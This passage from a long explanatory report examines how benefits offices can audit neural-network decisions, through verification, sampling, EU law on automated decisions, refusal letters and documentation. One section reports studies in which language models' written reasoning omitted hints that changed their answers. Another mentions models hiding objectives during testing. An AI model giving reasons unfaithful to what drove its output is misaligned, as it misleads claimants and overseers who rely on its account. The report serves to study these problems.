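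A proxy is not always a separate input that can be deleted. DeGrave and colleagues found that darker surrounding skin consistently pushed the networks towards "malignant", most noticeably in the network trained only on light skin. Their generator could not separate skin tone from lighting. They point out that both explanations are worrying, because manufacturers often design cameras to show light skin correctly, so a network that responds to lighting rather than skin tone can still affect patients with dark skin differently.

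Even a relevant input can put some patients at a disadvantage. The northern clinic writes reports with little detail, so its patients receive low scores for medical findings whatever their condition. A network that used only those findings, as the law seems to require, would still refuse them more often. Changing the postcode or the letterhead would not reveal this problem, because neither affects the network's output.

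The office could detect this by having independent doctors examine a random sample of claimants from both areas, without seeing the clinics' reports. If northern claimants receive higher refusal scores than others whom the doctors judge equally capable of work, something in the process disadvantages them. The comparison works even if nobody has guessed the proxy, but it does not identify the cause. The auditor would have to test possible causes, such as report length. The examinations are also expensive, and the doctors have their own biases.

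### Proving that an input has a limited effect

If an exclusion concerns an input that the network receives, the office may be able to prove that the network respects it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes formal verification as a mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region. A program searches for a counterexample and either finds one or proves that none exists.

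Suppose a small network computes its refusal score from the weakness of the medical evidence, x, which runs from 0 to 1, and from postcode, p, which is 1 for the north and 0 for everywhere else:

score = 0.6 × max(0, x + p − 1) + 0.3 × max(0, x − p)

The office wants to prove that switching the postcode never changes the score by more than 0.1. Each "max" is a unit that is either on or off, so the program can go through the possibilities:

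- If p = 0, the first unit receives x − 1, which is never positive, so it stays off. The score is 0.3x.
- If p = 1, the second unit receives x − 1 and stays off. The score is 0.6x.

Switching the postcode therefore changes the score by 0.3x, which exceeds 0.1 when x is greater than 1/3. The property is false, and the program can return x = 1 as a counterexample. With no medical evidence, the claimant scores 0.30 outside the north and 0.60 in it, so the claim is refused only in the north.

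The office could still prove the property for a smaller range, such as claims where x is at most 0.3, because the true difference there never exceeds 0.09. A fast method computes the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. The score lies between 0 and 0.18 in the north, and between 0 and 0.09 elsewhere. If the method ignores that both scores depend on the same x, it can conclude only that the difference is at most 0.18, which is not enough to prove the property.

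Such a method is sound but incomplete, meaning it never confirms a false property but may fail to confirm a true one. A complete method divides the range and repeats the calculation on each part. For x between 0 and 0.15, the calculation gives at most 0.09, which is within the limit. The upper half must be divided further, and repeated halving proves the property once the whole range is in five pieces. Other methods track x through the layers and obtain 0.3x directly.

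### Which networks are small enough to verify

Two units have four possible patterns of on and off, and 300 units have about 10^90. A program can exclude most patterns without examining them, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so the time needed can grow exponentially in the worst case. Memory is another limit, because common programs have to keep a network's weights and their own calculations on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the data between two processors, which let them complete a proof for one of the larger standard test networks, which classifies small photographs.

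In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. This annual competition for verification programs also introduced a new format for stating properties. The old format could not describe several runs of the same network, which an office needs to compare a claim with an identical one from another postcode.

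The size of network that can be verified depends partly on what the proof covers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit at roughly 10 million weights, beyond which programs run out of time or produce bounds too loose to be useful. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a score very close to a threshold may cross it in practice. Some programs verify the actual code, including the rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 units were already at the upper limit for these programs.

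Proofs are also out of reach for language models because there are too many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10 to the power of 470 possible texts of 100 pieces. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a proof about all texts is feasible only if a rule describes the permitted texts compactly. Such a rule might exist for a form with fixed fields, but "every medical report" does not qualify as one.

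Verification is realistic for a network that reads a table with a few dozen inputs. Researchers already apply it to fairness, which *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) describes as not taking sensitive features into account when assigning credit or jobs. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) presents a program that runs two copies of a network and searches for two people who differ only in a protected attribute but receive different results. If the program finishes without finding such a pair, it has proved that none exists, but larger networks usually have too many paths for it to finish. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts from networks that a verifier has proved fair for every possible input, trains them, and also checks the trained networks with ordinary tests.

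### Why a proxy escapes the proof

Suppose the office removes postcode from the small network and retrains it. The new network reads the clinic's letterhead, q, which is 1 for the northern clinic:

score = 0.6 × max(0, x + q − 1) + 0.3 × max(0, x − q)

A verifier will now prove that postcode has no effect, because p does not appear in the formula. The proof is correct, but patients of the northern clinic still score 0.6x and everyone else 0.3x. If nearly all northern claimants attend that clinic, little has changed for them.

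The proof changes only the postcode. In reality, a claimant who lived elsewhere would probably attend a different clinic, whose reports would have a different letterhead and perhaps be longer. To cover this, the office would have to specify what else changes with the postcode and by how much, which someone has to establish by observing clinics and patients. The office could prove a second property about the letterhead, but only after someone had thought to check the letterhead.

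Scans raise a further difficulty because the property to be verified must be stated mathematically. "Change no pixel by more than 1 per cent" is easy to state this way, but "add a fracture" or "add surgical ink" would require an exact description of every way a fracture or an ink mark can look.

### What 3,000 tests without a violation establish

If a network is too large for a proof, the office can draw claims at random, switch the postcode in each and count how often the decision changes. If a share r of all claims would show a violation, the probability of finding none in 3,000 is (1 − r)^3000, which is 5 per cent when r is about 0.1 per cent. After 3,000 claims without a violation, the office can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. In an office with 100,000 claims a year, the postcode could still decide the outcome for up to about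 100 people.

The limit is also weaker for small groups. If 5 per cent of claimants submit handwritten reports, the sample contains about 150 of them, and the limit for that group is about 2 per cent. To reach 0.1 per cent, the office would have to test 3,000 claims with handwritten reports.

A sample will probably miss a violation that is rare enough. If the violation affects one claim in 5,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 55 per cent chance of missing it. In the small network with postcode, violations occur only when x exceeds 1/3, so if nearly all claimants had strong evidence, a sample might well miss them, though a verifier finds them at once. However, the proof gives combinations that no claimant will ever present the same weight as any others, whereas a sample reflects the claims the office receives.

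Sampling works for networks of any size and does not require access to their weights. It can also test whether a letterhead or an ink mark affects the decision, if the office can alter the files convincingly. But the calculation assumes that next year's claims resemble this year's and that the office tests the same version of the network that it uses. If engineers find a violation, repair the network and repeat the test on the same 3,000 claims, the result no longer supports the limit, because the repair may work only on those claims.

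### From lawful criteria to a lawful network

Suppose the office's file now states that an analysis found the network's criteria to be medical findings and work history, that both are lawful, and that the network therefore complies with the law. The conclusion follows only with several further premises:

1. The network really uses the criteria that the analysis found.
2. It uses no others.
3. Each criterion is lawful in every case where it has an effect.
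4. The network combines the criteria lawfully.
5. The same holds for future claims and for the version in use.
6. The office uses the output lawfully.

Interventions and, for less direct methods, known-answer networks can support the first premise well.

The weakest premise is that the network uses no other criteria, because it rules out every property anyone might name. A proof or a sample can limit the effect of postcode, letterhead and report length one at a time, but the list of possible criteria is endless. DeGrave and colleagues widened the search by letting dermatologists name whatever they saw, but they still warn that human habits of perception may have hidden patterns peculiar to the networks.

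Whether each criterion is lawful is a legal judgment that depends on details the file may omit. For example, "work history" is a lawful criterion if it shows what a claimant can still do. But the same label would describe a quite different criterion if the network treats years spent raising children as a sign of unwillingness to work.

A network can also combine individually lawful criteria in an unlawful way, which an inspection that only lists the criteria would not reveal. For example, the network might give a single gap in employment so much weight that no medical evidence could outweigh it, although the statute requires the office to consider both.

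The last two premises depend on what happens after the inspection. Claims change, engineers retrain the network, and an office might inspect a network for use in speeding up approvals and then use it to refuse claims. Such changes would make the conclusion false, even though the analysis would stay the same.

Inspection is more useful for proving a breach than for certifying compliance. If the office grants a claim in one postcode and refuses the same claim in another, that one case is enough to show that the network breaches a rule excluding postcode from its decisions, even if it does everything else correctly.

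Caputo argues that if technical methods could reliably show that a system "relied only on legally-relevant considerations", courts could return to reviewing the substance of decisions and depend less on procedure. He compares such systems with human officials, whose minds nobody can inspect. An examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know what moved her, and her written reasons give only her own account. A network can at least be run again with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes.

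The comparison is fair, but the hope depends on the premise that the network uses no other criteria. Caputo calls this part of his argument speculative and says that current techniques give limited insight into large models. He also expects judges to check that experts carried out and reviewed a suitable analysis, much as judges now check scientific evidence. That would still be a review of procedure, though a better one than examining only the official's own account.

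Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence that a model's bias is within limits or that it has a particular ability. They don't accept them as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, because a model whose hidden objective doesn't show during testing produces the same results as a model without one. They call a safety claim fragile, even if it is true, when no independent party can reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

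One proposal for testing claims about absence combines probes and patching with a comparison of the model before and after training, which would show when the relevant property arose. An independent body would set the minimum results in advance. Its proponents concede that even a reproducible result may rest on a wrong account of what the model is doing, but they hope agreement between the three methods would make this less likely.

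Concealment is a smaller worry for a benefits office than for the developer of a large language model, because there is no obvious reason why a network that scores disability claims would behave differently during a test. The office's difficulty is that the network may use a criterion nobody has thought to test for. A sparse autoencoder might help identify candidates, but neither it nor a probe can establish that every criterion has been found.

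The office can get closer to a complete list of criteria through the system's design. If a concept bottleneck passes on only a yes or no for each concept, its final formula cannot use any other criteria, so the office can focus its search on the network that produces those answers.

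## Giving reasons for a single decision

The claimant whose disability claim scored 0.80 needs to know why the office refused it, whether it was allowed to, and what she can do now. She doesn't need a full account of the network. In the EU, much of her right to this information comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people extra rights when a decision is based solely on automated processing. Two judgments on credit scoring determine how far these rights extend. Both concern private companies, but the GDPR also applies to benefits offices.

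### SCHUFA: when a score counts as the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender turned a woman down because of negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

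If SCHUFA was right that it had made no decision, nobody had to give the loan applicant an explanation, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's warning that this interpretation would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22", the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

The CJEU (2023) ruled that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects her to a similar degree. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself the decision.

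The benefits office refuses every claim its network scores above 0.50, so the score clearly qualifies as a decision under Article 22. If the office bought its scores from a supplier, the supplier might also owe the claimant an explanation. Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if nobody objects, unless they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and provides safeguards. A benefits office will normally need such a law. Because medical findings are health data, the office also needs the claimant's explicit consent or a substantial public interest to base a decision on them.

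The judgment does not specify how often people must depart from a score before the score stops being the decision. "Almost all cases" was the German court's description of the facts, and the CJEU did not turn it into a threshold. If officials overrule the network in 3 per cent of claims, the office is probably in the same position as SCHUFA. At 30 per cent the answer is much less certain, especially if officials overrule the network on only one type of claim.

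### Dun & Bradstreet: the procedure actually applied

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her afterwards suggested that her credit standing was very good. The company said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The ruling became final, but the company told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, considered that the company had done enough.

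She sued again. The court in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that the company had to disclose her data, the formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also concluded that the company should supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

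In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and in plain language, so that the person can contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. The company can't use the complexity of its calculations as an excuse.

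The word "actually" matters most for the claimant, because it means that a clear account of some other calculation is not enough. Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to explain the assessment that the phone company had received and why it differed from the one it had shown her. The Court thus requires a faithful explanation, meaning an accurate account of what the output depended on.

It also suggested that the Austrian court could find an explanation sufficient if it told her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This helps an office that uses a deep network, because the office can rerun a claim with altered inputs even if nobody understands the weights.

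### What the ruling leaves open for a deep network

The Court did not say which changes the company must report. With three inputs, the office could give the claimant the results for all eight combinations of actual and reference values. If the input is her whole medical report, the number of possible changes is practically unlimited, so somebody has to choose which ones to report.

It is also unclear what the "principles" of a deep network are. A person who designs a scoring formula can state the principles behind it, but nobody wrote any for the network. An office can only describe regularities it has found in the network's behaviour, and the Court did not say how accurate such a description must be.

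One paragraph of the judgment requires an explanation that lets the person understand which of her data the company used. The Court's non-binding press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". An office that listed only "medical findings, work history, postcode" might satisfy that paragraph read on its own, but it would hardly have explained a procedure.

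The Austrian court had also asked whether the person must be able to check that the explanation is true. The CJEU did not answer directly, but pointed out that she can demand the data about herself to correct them, and that material containing other people's data or trade secrets goes to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much she may see. In practice, an official or a judge may therefore be the one who checks whether the explanation is faithful.

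### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right is weaker if an official really decides the claim, because the decision is then not solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is meant for such cases too. According to the official text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. That list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

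She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Article 86 does not mention the system's criteria. An office might argue that it complies by telling her that a network scored her claim, that an official relied on the score, and that the main element was her medical evidence. She could reply that postcode was also a main element, since it raised her score by 0.20. The wording supports either reading. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR remains the main source of that right for fully automated decisions.

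The date from which Article 86 applies is also open to argument. The *Article 86* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the Act as originally published, gives 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the rules in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. But Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the official text marks no amendment to it, which suggests that it has applied since 2 August 2026.

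A cautious office would answer requests now. The AI Act Service Desk's text of Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", which casts doubt on the objection that no system can count as high-risk before December 2027 because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk.

### Three versions of the refusal letter

The office could explain the refusal with attributions, which here are the Shapley values calculated earlier:

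> Our computer program gave your claim a refusal score of 0.80. A typical claim scores 0.30. Your medical findings account for 0.27 of the difference, your postcode for 0.14 and your work history for 0.09.

The claimant learns that her postcode counted against her, which gives her a reason to complain. But an input's share is not the same as the effect of changing that input. With typical medical findings, her score would have been 0.45, yet she may subtract 0.27 from 0.80, get 0.53, and wrongly conclude that the office would still have refused her.

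The office can also keep postcode out of the letter by comparing her with a typical claimant from the north, which reduces the postcode's share to zero.

A counterfactual gives her more practical information:

> We refused your claim because its refusal score was 0.80, above our limit of 0.50. If your medical findings had been those of a typical claimant, the score would have been 0.45 and we would have granted your claim.

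The letter is accurate but omits the postcode, though the office may not have intended to hide anything. Changing only her work history to a typical one would have given her a score of 0.70, and changing only her postcode to the reference postcode would have given her 0.60. Only the medical findings could change the outcome by themselves, so a program that looks for the fewest changes will always produce this letter.

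Someone with exactly her findings, a typical work history and an address outside the north would have scored 0.50 and received the benefit. She will probably conclude, however, that her health alone decided the outcome.

The third letter gives legal reasons:

> You qualify for this benefit if your health prevents you from doing any regular work. Your doctor's report of 3 March records pain when you stand but no difficulty when you sit. We conclude that you can do seated work and do not meet this condition. You can appeal within one month.

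Only this version connects the facts of her case to the statute. She can answer it with a new medical report. But the office could have sent the same letter even if its network had refused her because of her postcode alone.

A better letter would combine the legal reasons with the results of tests on each input:

> A computer program also scored your claim. We refuse claims that score above 0.50, and yours scored 0.80. It would have scored 0.45 with typical medical findings, 0.70 with a typical work history, and 0.60 with a postcode outside the north.

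This letter probably comes closest to what the CJEU described. It would also embarrass the office if the statute makes postcode irrelevant. In that case, an official should decide the claim again without the score, because even an honest letter would not make the criterion lawful.

### Explanations when interests conflict

Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations added after a decision cannot do what the law expects of them when the two sides have opposing interests. A company and a hospital looking for faults in a diagnostic network both want the most informative explanation. But if a bank refuses a loan and the applicant suspects discrimination, the bank is better off with an explanation she can't use against it.

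The bank can choose among many defensible explanations, so it does not have to lie. It selects the model, the explanation method, the settings and the reference data. Bordt and colleagues trained two models on a diabetes dataset. The models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP gave different explanations even for a case where both made the same prediction. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations for a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those for the same kind of classifier trained on random labels.

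The choice of model can determine whether a simple counterfactual exists. On the breast cancer data, linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one input. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had none, although its error rate was similarly low.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that an outsider can check an explanation only if she can run the system on cases of her own choosing. But with that access, she can test directly for discrimination and doesn't need the explanation.

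The argument still largely applies to a benefits office, although the office, unlike a bank, has a legal duty to pay people who qualify and makes no profit from refusing them. The argument only requires that the office would prefer not to lose appeals, which is true of most authorities.

A better reply is to take the choice away from the office. A law could fix the reference values and require the office to report the effect of every input, or the claimant could choose the changes herself. If she asks for her score with a postcode outside the north, the only correct answer is 0.60. Bordt and colleagues would probably accept this, since they want the examiner, not the operator, to design the tests. But letting the claimant choose doesn't protect her from criteria she would never think of, and changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations, of which 20 inputs already give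 190 pairs.

The claim that explanations are unnecessary also depends on there being an examiner. Most claimants have only the letter, and they use it to decide whether to appeal. A letter that mentions postcode might lead to an examination that would otherwise never happen, so leaving it out can do harm.

Bordt and colleagues' criticism is convincing for summaries that leave the office some choice, but less convincing for single results that anyone with access to the network can reproduce. They expect much of it not to apply to readable models, although they knew of no research on such models in situations where the parties' interests conflict.

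### Reasons written by language models

Offices may want a language model to write these letters. If one network scores the claim and a separate language model receives only the file and the word "refused", the language model has no information about what raised the score. It can write a fluent justification from the medical report, but this would match the scoring network's criteria only by coincidence.

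If the same language model recommends a decision and writes out its reasoning, however, the reasoning might describe what led to the recommendation. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often it does. They asked models questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, so the reasoning usually omitted the likely cause of the switch.

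Another 2025 study, by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, used no hints. They asked models, for example, whether one thing was bigger than another, and then whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. This happened in 13 per cent of question pairs for GPT-4o mini, but only 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length before answering.

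The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet have different denominators, so they need not contradict each other. Chen and colleagues counted only answers that a hint had changed, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues counted all pairs, including the great majority where nothing went wrong. All these models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that a model's written reasoning almost always revealed a hint if the model had to work through several steps to use it. This is more reassuring for complicated calculations than for a postcode or a name, which a model can react to without working anything out. The hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks fit this pattern, as the written reasoning did not mention race or sex.

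An office can measure how often its system's written reasons omit a factor that affected the recommendation. Suppose it runs 1,000 files through a language model twice, changing only the postcode, and the recommendation changes in 40. If the written reasons mention location in three of those files, they omit it in 37, or 93 per cent. The office should also run the same files twice unchanged, because language models can answer the same question differently. If ten recommendations change anyway, about a quarter of the 40 changes may be due to chance.

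### Checking a letter against the statute

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) propose in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* that a computer can also check whether a letter is legally sound. Their system checks letters about CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. A language model translates the programme's rules into formal logic, and the system puts the letter's explanation and the facts of the case into the same form. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, then tests whether the explanation and the facts are compatible with the rules. If they are not, it identifies the smallest set of conflicting statements and the legal provisions they come from.

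Suppose the disability statute allows a refusal only if the claimant can sit through a working day and needs no unscheduled rest. The letter refuses her claim because she can sit, but the file records that she needs to lie down several times a day. The solver would report a contradiction and point to the rule about rest. A clerk might miss this, because the letter reads well and its statement about sitting is correct.

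Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla assembled 50 cases from published appeal decisions and report that the method found legal violations in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. Appeals involve disputed decisions, so the cases can't show how common such errors are in ordinary letters. The researchers also had to reconstruct the original explanations and facts from the appeal decisions. A contradiction shows that the explanation fails to justify the decision, but the decision itself may still be correct.

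The method can't detect an unfaithful letter either. If network B refuses a claimant who can sit all day and needs no rest, a letter citing these facts would pass the check, even though only her postcode affected the decision. A faithful letter, which would say "we refused your claim because you live in the north", would fail. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla present their method as a complement to auditing the model. The office needs their method to check the letter against the law, and an audit to check it against the network.

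### The comparison with human officials

People are also unreliable at reporting their own motives. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers asked. An official may likewise refuse a claim because of a postcode and sincerely believe she had another reason.

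Some lawyers conclude that the existing standard for giving reasons is sufficient for networks too, a view Slosser, Olsen and Hildebrandt defend. The advantage is that an authority remains responsible for its stated reasons however it produced the decision, and the citizen can question those reasons in ordinary language. A stricter rule for machines could also favour human officials merely because nobody can test them.

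One proposal for holding caseworkers and programs to the same standard is to have a caseworker and a program each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official then signs the more convincing draft without knowing which is which. This would be a reasonable test of drafting quality, but the official could choose the program's draft even if its excellent reasons had nothing to do with how the program reached its recommendation.

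The opposing view is that legitimacy depends on what guided the decision. An office has the authority to refuse a benefit only because a legislature has set conditions for it. If the refusal was based on the claimant's postcode, the office did not apply those conditions, even if she happened not to meet them. On this view, she is also entitled to see that the office applied the same rules to her as to everyone else, and a letter written to fit the result can't show her that.

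In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) explain why the comparison with human decision-makers may not hold. They argue that the duty to give reasons is mainly meant to influence the person who decides. An official who knows she must justify a refusal works more slowly, takes more care and may change her mind when she can't find a good reason. A network's output is already fixed when a program generates the explanation. The duty also lets people contest decisions, respects both sides as responsible human beings, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think that machine-made explanations serve only the last of these purposes well, and they worry that such explanations could make people accept bad decisions.

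Their claim about contesting decisions is too strong. A claimant who learns that different medical findings would have brought her score down to 0.45 knows what evidence to get. An explanation can also affect what the office does if an official has to read the test results before the letter goes out. If the official sees that postcode raised the score by 0.20, she can stop the refusal.

The comparison with human officials explains why courts accept reasons that may be unfaithful. A judge can rerun a network's decision with a different postcode, which she can't do with an official's. A network also applies the same hidden criterion to all 100,000 claims a year, whereas an official may have private prejudices that her colleagues don't share. Both differences are good reasons to demand more of the office when it uses a network, at least for properties that it can easily test.

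### The official who signs what the network proposes

Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, which the CJEU cited in the Dun & Bradstreet case, an office can't escape the rules on automated decisions by putting an official's name under every refusal. The official must have the authority and competence to change the result, and her review must be more than a token gesture. *SCHUFA* supports this, because the Court looked at what happened after a low score and not at who formally refused the loan. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, whereas the official works for the office that runs the network, so a court might be more willing to accept her review as the real decision.

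The share of proposals that officials overrule is, by itself, weak evidence of how carefully they review them. If a network is right in 97 of 100 claims, a conscientious official should overrule it three times, but an official who rejects three proposals at random would have the same overrule rate.

The office can learn more by planting errors. It could take 100 old claims that independent doctors have assessed, reverse the network's proposal in 20 of them, and give all 100 to officials as if they were new. If the officials follow the wrong proposal in 18 of the 20, their signature is almost no safeguard against errors. If they correct 15, the office has good evidence that they decide for themselves, at least when the errors are as obvious as these.

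The order of work probably matters too. If the official sees 0.80 first and then looks for reasons in the file, she is justifying a result she already has. If a language model also drafts the letter, she doesn't have to look for reasons at all. The office could instead require her to write down her decision and her main reasons before she sees the score. The letter could then give the reasons of someone who had read the file, and the office could use the score to pick out claims for a second look. At twenty minutes a claim, 100,000 claims a year would take about 33,000 hours, roughly the work of 20 full-time officials. An office that bought the network to save those hours will be reluctant to do this.

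## Documenting the system and opening it to auditors and courts

A claimant who distrusts the refusal letter and the official who signed it can appeal or sue. By the time a judge reads her case, engineers may have retrained the network and the official may have changed jobs. The judge depends on what the office recorded and on whether an expert can check those records against the version of the network that scored the claim.

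### What the file should contain

The table outlines the documentation file for the benefits office's network. Its last column separates records of how people built and used the system from records of what its output depends on.

| Item | What the office records | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and role | The decision the network serves, what happens above 0.50, what officials may change, who is responsible | Process |
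| Data | Where the old claims came from, who decided them, which groups or periods are missing | Process, though it can suggest criteria to test |
| Training | Type of network, settings, random seed, the error the program minimised | Process |
| Version | A digital fingerprint of the weights and of all other software that affects the score | Process |
| Performance tests | Error rates, overall and by group, and how the office knew the right answer | Results, but not the criteria behind them |
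| Criteria found | Each property, its direction and range of cases, and the test that supports it | Learned criteria |
| Known limits | Properties nobody tested, tests that failed, kinds of claim too rare to test | Gaps in knowledge of the learned criteria |
| Changes | Each change, its date and reason, and who approved it | Process, unless it compares criteria before and after |
| Decision log | Everything needed to rerun a single claim | Process, but it lets others test for criteria |

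Only the entries for criteria and known limits deal directly with what the network learned. The other seven could be accurate even for network B, which relied on postcode alone.

A useful entry on criteria is specific enough for someone else to repeat the test. It might read:

> For version 4.2, we switched the postcode between north and elsewhere in 3,000 claims drawn at random from 2025. The decision changed in 61. Only 40 of the sampled claims had handwritten reports, too few for a separate result. An outside auditor repeated the test and got the same figures.

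At that rate, postcode would determine the outcome of about 2,000 of the office's 100,000 claims a year. If the statute makes postcode irrelevant, the office has documented that it is breaking the law. Few offices will record this voluntarily, which is a good reason for the law to require it.

### A log that lets someone rerun a decision

Repeating a decision requires the network's exact inputs and settings as well as its weights. The claimant's medical score of 0.4 came from a program that converts reports into numbers. If the office has since replaced that program, the same report might yield 0.5 and a different refusal score. The log must therefore contain the original report, the numbers the network received, the version, the threshold and the exact score. For a language model that chooses words partly at random, the log must also contain the random seed. A separate entry should record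 what the official saw and what she changed.

A rerun that returns 0.80 confirms that the office calculated the score correctly from those numbers. It doesn't explain the score, but the claimant's expert can now change the postcode and run the claim again to see how the score changes. To allow such reruns, the office has to keep medical records, which conflicts with the duty not to store personal data longer than necessary. A sensible limit is the end of the last possible appeal.

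### What current rules require

| Rules | Who must comply, and when | Closest requirement to documenting criteria |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11 to 14 and Annex IV | High-risk systems: from 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit eligibility, from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | A description of the system's general logic and the relevance of its parameters |
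| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal institutions, since 2019 | An explanation to the person that includes the criteria used to evaluate her data |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Central government departments, as a matter of policy since 2024 | A public record of the tool's purpose, data, model and role in decisions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI, which had a year from April 2025 | Testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring |

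None of the four demands evidence about internal criteria, and none requires the kind of intervention that would verify a behavioural one.

The EU's list is the longest. Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes into service and keep it up to date. The provider is the supplier if the office buys the network, and the office itself if it builds one. Annex IV covers nearly every process item in the file above. It mentions the relevance of parameters only among the design specifications, so a supplier could list the inputs and how important the designers expected each to be, without stating the network's decision criteria. Article 12 requires automatic logs, but specifies their minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. As adopted in 2024, the Act did not require systems that public authorities already use to comply until 2 August 2030.

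Article 13 requires enough transparency for users to interpret the output, and Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" it. Seth and Sankarapu point out that Article 14 does not specify how faithful an interpretation must be or how to check it. A supplier could therefore offer saliency maps and claim compliance without showing that the maps reflect what the network does.

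Canada's directive comes closest to what a claimant needs. Since its 2023 revision, it has required departments that use a system above the lowest impact level to refuse someone a benefit to tell that person the criteria and principal factors behind the decision. It also requires departments to secure the right to examine and test proprietary systems. However, it doesn't prescribe how to establish that the stated criteria are the ones the system uses, so a department could list the criteria the system's designers intended.

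The US memorandum lets an agency without access to a model test it by submitting cases and observing the outputs. Such tests can reveal that a postcode changes decisions, but only if the agency thinks to vary the postcode.

### Caputo's dossier

Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they rely on. They would have to give notice of any material change to the model and explain it. Courts would defer to agencies whose systems had passed a proper audit.

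The dossier resembles the file above and adds a plan for monitoring, a record of attempts to make the system fail, and the limits that a supplier's contract imposes. If trade secrecy prevents the agency from documenting something, the agency has to state what is missing and why. The main novelty is legal, since the dossier would be part of the administrative record and a claimant could therefore challenge a decision by arguing that the agency's tests were inadequate.

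The proposal's requirements for documenting decision criteria are weaker. An agency would document which explanations the system can produce, such as importance scores for inputs, and the known limitations of those explanations, but the system would not have to be explainable.

Network B could pass these checks because weak findings and northern postcodes always coincide in the old files. Its error rate there is zero for northern claimants and for everyone else, so the comparison Caputo wants between groups would show no difference. Testing for failures would expose the network only if someone tried a case that paired a northern postcode with strong findings. A compulsory entry for decision criteria, with the evidence for each, would solve much of this problem.

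### Whether a court can rely on an unsettled audit

Under deference to audit, a court would presume that the technical parts of a decision were reasonable if the agency had kept its dossier, run the required tests and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by asserting that AI is untrustworthy. Caputo would have the agency's own staff share the auditing with GAO, inspectors general and a central body for high-impact systems, because internal auditors may miss the same problems as the people they review.

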